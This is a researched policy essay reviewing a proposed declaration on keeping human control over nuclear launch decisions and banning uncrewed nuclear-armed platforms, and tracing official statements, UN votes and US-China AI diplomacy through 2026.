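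It is unclear how autonomous Russia's Poseidon torpedo will be. One Russian report suggested that it could use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to follow a simple and fairly direct route. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues saw no evidence that it could choose its own target. They worried more about how long it would take to arrive. At 70 knots, it would need about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, so two governments could agree to stop a war while the weapon was still on its way. Russia would then have to recall it, but it may not be able to receive the order because radio works poorly under water.

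The B-21 Raider, the new American bomber, is an easier case. The Air Force conceived it as "optionally manned", but Kahn reports its position that the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons only with a human flying it. General Robin Rand, then in charge of the bomber force, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for the nuclear mission. On 9 July 2026 the Air Force confirmed that the B-21 would fly with two pilots, according to *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (D'Urso, 2026). That decision fits the policy Kahn describes, but it does not commit the Air Force to never flying the aircraft uncrewed.

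The B-21 bomber is close to entering service. In November 2026 the Air Force announced that a test aircraft had released a conventional weapon, and the first B-21s should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027, as Cook (2026) reports in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone*. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100, which will be able to carry conventional weapons, nuclear bombs and a nuclear cruise missile. The ban does not cover the cruise missile, even though it is uncrewed, because it is a delivery vehicle.

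### Endurance against control

One argument for uncrewed nuclear platforms is that they have no crew to tire. Crews of the B-2 stealth bomber have flown missions of about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours and could stay up for several days with refuelling. A government that could keep some of its weapons in the air that long would have less reason to fear a surprise attack on its bases. It could also move the aircraft nearer to an enemy as a warning and later recall them, which is impossible with a ballistic missile in flight. Kahn accepts that such platforms might strengthen deterrence.

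Drones might also appeal to poorer nuclear states as a cheap alternative to bombers, but cheap drones would be easier to shoot down. Poseidon's benefit to Russia is also limited because, although it could get past American missile defences, it can only reach ships and coastal targets.

By contrast, a drone on patrol has nobody aboard to take physical charge of the weapon when something fails. Control depends on the radio link and the onboard software. Engineers can program a drone to fly home if it loses contact, but that doesn't always work. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. If the drone had been carrying a nuclear weapon, Iran would have gained a warhead or there would have been a crisis over who should recover it.

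The link that lets operators recall a drone also gives intruders a way in. In the worst case that Horowitz and colleagues describe, a third party takes over one state's nuclear drone and uses it against another state, which then retaliates against the owner. Cutting the link makes intrusion harder, though not impossible, because malicious software can also enter during maintenance. It also prevents recall, which seriously weakens the case for uncrewed platforms, since recall is their main advantage over missiles.

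If a nuclear-armed drone strayed across a border, the other side would also have to guess whether someone had sent it deliberately. A stray bomber creates the same uncertainty, but its crew can turn around or answer the radio. For a state with submarines that an enemy cannot find, keeping a nuclear-armed aircraft in the air for a few extra days hardly seems worth these risks.

### Whether any state has accepted the ban

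No nuclear-armed state appears to have accepted the second commitment, even as a non-binding pledge. The American position on the B-21 comes closest, but it covers only one aircraft, and the United States could change it unilaterally.

In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a goal for governments. They describe it as achievable in the near term because they believe no such system is operating yet. Their ban is narrower than Kahn's because it would allow a nuclear-armed drone under remote control. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its systems conventional. Kahn's version has the same gap, since if the United States ever flew a B-21 without a crew, China and Russia would have to take its word that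 the bombs inside were conventional.

Russia would be the hardest of the five to persuade, because signing a ban that covered the Poseidon drone would be a real concession. It has one Poseidon submarine on sea trials and a second under construction.

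## The joint declaration and how governments and arms-control specialists responded

A government can issue a declaration as soon as its leaders agree on the wording, but the United States needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Kahn would have preferred a treaty but thought one unlikely in 2022. Her declaration, which she calls a "building block" for cooperation, would start with shared aims, and governments could add guidelines as they learned more about military AI.

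Later events have supported Kahn's pessimism about treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to a world with three leading nuclear powers. It adds that domestic politics could block a treaty or stop a government from carrying one out.

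But a government can also abandon a declaration easily. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in general, and a year later, under a new president, it voted against a similar one (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Kahn does not say who could ask to revise her text or whether all five powers would have to agree. Without rules for revision, a government that wanted a nuclear-armed drone could present its change of mind as an update.

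Kahn wanted the declaration early, before any state had systems to defend. Perry World House gives a further reason not to wait. AI changes quickly, but armed forces absorb it slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years, not months. This also weakens Kahn's worry that firm rules would soon go out of date. But the period in which states can accept limits without giving anything up may be ending. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret large flows of data, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Analysing data is very different from launching missiles, but commanders who depend on such software will be less willing to accept limits on it.

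### A cheap promise that nobody can check

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that promises like Kahn's are too easy to make. By this account, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping readily agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of the launch decision because neither would ever have considered letting AI make it. Political leaders trust their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed handing over the nuclear decision would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

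This is persuasive for a leader who is alive and in contact with the armed forces, but less so for one who expects to die in the first strike. Soviet leaders also disliked sharing power, yet they developed Perimeter, the semi-automatic retaliation system. If only one person can order a launch, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing that person, so the Chinese rule could even be a reason to want an automatic backup. The argument also has little bearing on early warning, where officers and officials choose the software and the leader may never hear about it.

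A promise that requires little of governments now can still be useful, because they will agree to it more readily before they have a reason to break it. If a government is later tempted to break it, its own officials can cite the promise when they object, and its rivals can accuse it of breaking its word. That is roughly how Kahn expects norms to discourage destabilising uses of AI. There is no direct evidence yet that such promises work for AI in nuclear command, since no government is known to have wanted an automated launch system and dropped the idea because of a declaration.

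Verification is a harder problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show Russia whether the United States has automated its launch orders or still requires a person to approve them. Inspectors could examine the software, but technicians could change it afterward, and the visit might teach Russia how to disable the system. No nuclear power is likely to allow such an inspection. Outsiders could check the ban on uncrewed platforms a little more easily, because they can at least see the aircraft and submarines.

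Perry World House offers a limited way around the secrecy. Much military AI comes from commercial companies, so some of the standards and testing methods for it are already public, and governments could cite them in an agreement without describing classified programmes. A signatory could promise to put its warning software through a named test, though its rivals would still have to trust its account of the results.

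Kahn's declaration would therefore reassure a rival only if the rival already thought the signatory had little to gain from cheating. Rivals would find this hardest to believe of a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, and they would most want to check that government's promise.

### Official statements from 2022 to 2024

Three of the five powers had accepted much of the first commitment, human control over nuclear use, before Kahn published her essay. In a working paper for the August 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 27 October, eight days before the essay appeared, the Biden administration released its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy.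 In it, the Defense Department promised to always keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear use, a commitment that CNAS (2024) calls formal and unequivocal.

Kahn mentions neither document. Her evidence of Western views is Shanahan's 2019 opposition to algorithmic control, a British strategy that favours "human-machine teaming", and France's commitment to keep all weapons under human command. The two documents she leaves out would have supported her claim that the promise matched existing policy. They also reduce what her declaration would have added, because the three Western powers had already promised human involvement in more stages than her wording covers. The main gains would have been Chinese and Russian signatures and the ban on uncrewed platforms.

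In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and invited other countries to join. The first version called on every state to maintain human control over nuclear decisions, in almost the same words as the 2022 working paper. The version that more than 40 countries had endorsed by November omitted that clause. The Political Declaration shows that Washington could gather support for a non-binding text on military AI, but it is not a precedent for a nuclear pledge, and neither China nor Russia joined.

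The closest step to Kahn's proposal came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was China's first such joint statement with the United States. But it involved only two of the five powers and was just a sentence in the accounts of the meeting. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and did not mention early warning or uncrewed platforms.

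Congress put a related principle into law the following month. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section is a statement of policy, so it sets no test that new software must pass. It also concerns carrying out the order more than the information that led to it, so it is closer to Kahn's "final human confirmation" than to her wider "human engagement".

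Russia appears to have made no comparable pledge. Its missile commander has said only that automating the launch decision is "currently impractical".

### The UN vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The committee vote on 6 November was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

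The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is not legally binding. In its main paragraph, the Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also calls for confidence-building measures. The preamble takes note of the Biden-Xi statement and urges "other similar explicit declarations", which is close to what Kahn proposed three years earlier. The demand for human control is wider than her request for final confirmation because it applies to the whole command system. The Assembly does not ask for a ban on uncrewed platforms.

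None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Most of what is known about their reasons comes from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), which summarises the delegations' explanations.

| State | Vote | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States |
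| France | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run and disclose theirs |
| India | Abstained | None reported |
| Israel | Against | None reported |
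| North Korea | Against | None reported |

Kahn wrote that nuclear-armed states had a "consensus" that humans should control when and how they use nuclear weapons. The vote does not disprove this. None of the reported reasons was that machines should decide, and the three Western powers had themselves already promised human involvement. Their limited complaint about the text is accurate, since the Assembly mentioned benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification. They seem to have wanted to remain free to use AI in their command systems, which human control over the final decision would allow.

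However, sharing a principle did not lead states to agree on even a non-binding text. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the four nuclear-weapon states that voted no wanted to avoid the expectations such a text can create. If so, this would be a problem for Kahn's proposal, because a declaration that nobody can enforce or verify works only by creating expectations.

Russia's objection is more ambiguous. Kahn had asked for talks among the nuclear-weapon states, so Russia could accept her forum while rejecting the Assembly's. It could also keep calling the subject premature for as long as the five nuclear-weapon states fail to discuss it. Pakistan's objection would also apply to Kahn's declaration, since she offers one formula to states with quite different command systems and secrecy practices.

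In a much harsher statement at the same session, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation was explaining its opposition to the separate resolution on military AI in general, not its vote on this one. Klare considers the two American votes consistent.

### Diplomacy in 2026

The Assembly put the command-and-control question on its agenda for autumn 2026. It is unclear whether a second resolution came to a vote. In October the UN also announced an initiative on military AI in general, as ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

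All five powers Kahn had in mind belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its 2026 review conference was an obvious place for a joint statement. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. A new promise about AI therefore had little chance there.

On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons asked nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The 75 parties have renounced nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The appeal adds outside pressure,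 but it can't provide the mutual reassurance among rivals that Kahn sought.

The United States and China made more progress between themselves. Donald Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, and the Chinese government's account included the line "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks this line echoes the 2024 statement. The new line is broader, though, and does not mention nuclear weapons. The American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

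On 10 November, shortly before the two leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next step to be an exchange of practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

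A working channel would supply the hotline that Kahn's proposal lacks. An American official could tell Beijing that faulty software had caused a change in alert level. That would help only if the official knew enough about nuclear forces to explain the fault and the Chinese side believed the explanation. Bessent has described the channel's alerts as warnings about serious incidents involving AI models, so its staff may know about software companies but have no access to missile-warning centres.

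### Specialists and rival proposals

There is no known published reply devoted to Kahn's essay and no documented evidence that it influenced a government. The Western working paper, the closest match to her first commitment, came out before she wrote. She later worked on military AI norms at the Pentagon, which gave her a possible route to influence but does not show that the government adopted her ideas. Other specialists may have cited the essay, but citations would show only that they had read it.

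Three months after Kahn's essay, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) examined how AI in nuclear command could affect strategic stability. The project included an exercise, and its report covers technical ways to make AI safer and proposed confidence-building measures, with scales for rating them. Rating several measures side by side is an advantage over Kahn's approach, because she argues for one declaration without asking whether, for example, an incident hotline would reduce more risk for the same diplomatic effort.

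Lonergan classes the 2026 US-China plans as confidence-building measures because they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She expects such measures to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. Kahn's declaration would do less of either, but unlike a dialogue alone, it would set a limit on conduct. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology also favour regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and note that the September summit produced no formal AI agreement. Officials could combine the two approaches by using a regular dialogue to explain how they were keeping a commitment like the one Kahn proposes.

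The Arms Control Association has concentrated on what happens before the final decision. Kimball warned in July 2026 that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the decisions that rely on them. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the related concern that commanders under pressure may receive an algorithm's menu of responses that leaves out more creative human solutions. Suppose the software lists three possible strikes and omits the option of waiting for a second sensor. If the president confirms one of the three, a person has made the final decision, as Kahn's narrow wording requires, but only from the options the software listed.

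*AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the association's magazine, Arms Control Today, in November 2026, went further and argued that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. An invented example is a rule that two officers must check the raw data from two independent sensors before a warning reaches the president. A government could test its crews against that rule, which it can't do with a phrase like "human control".

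More precise rules are also harder for rivals to negotiate, because each would have to reveal something about how its warning system works. CNAS (2025) expected talks with China and Russia to be difficult because both had poor relations with Washington and were coordinating more closely with each other. A vague declaration avoids some of that difficulty, and Perry World House thinks AI in the nuclear field may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear issues. But it also notes that governments have made no formal commitment to renounce letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon, even though they have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea. In a new project, it is looking for measures that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.
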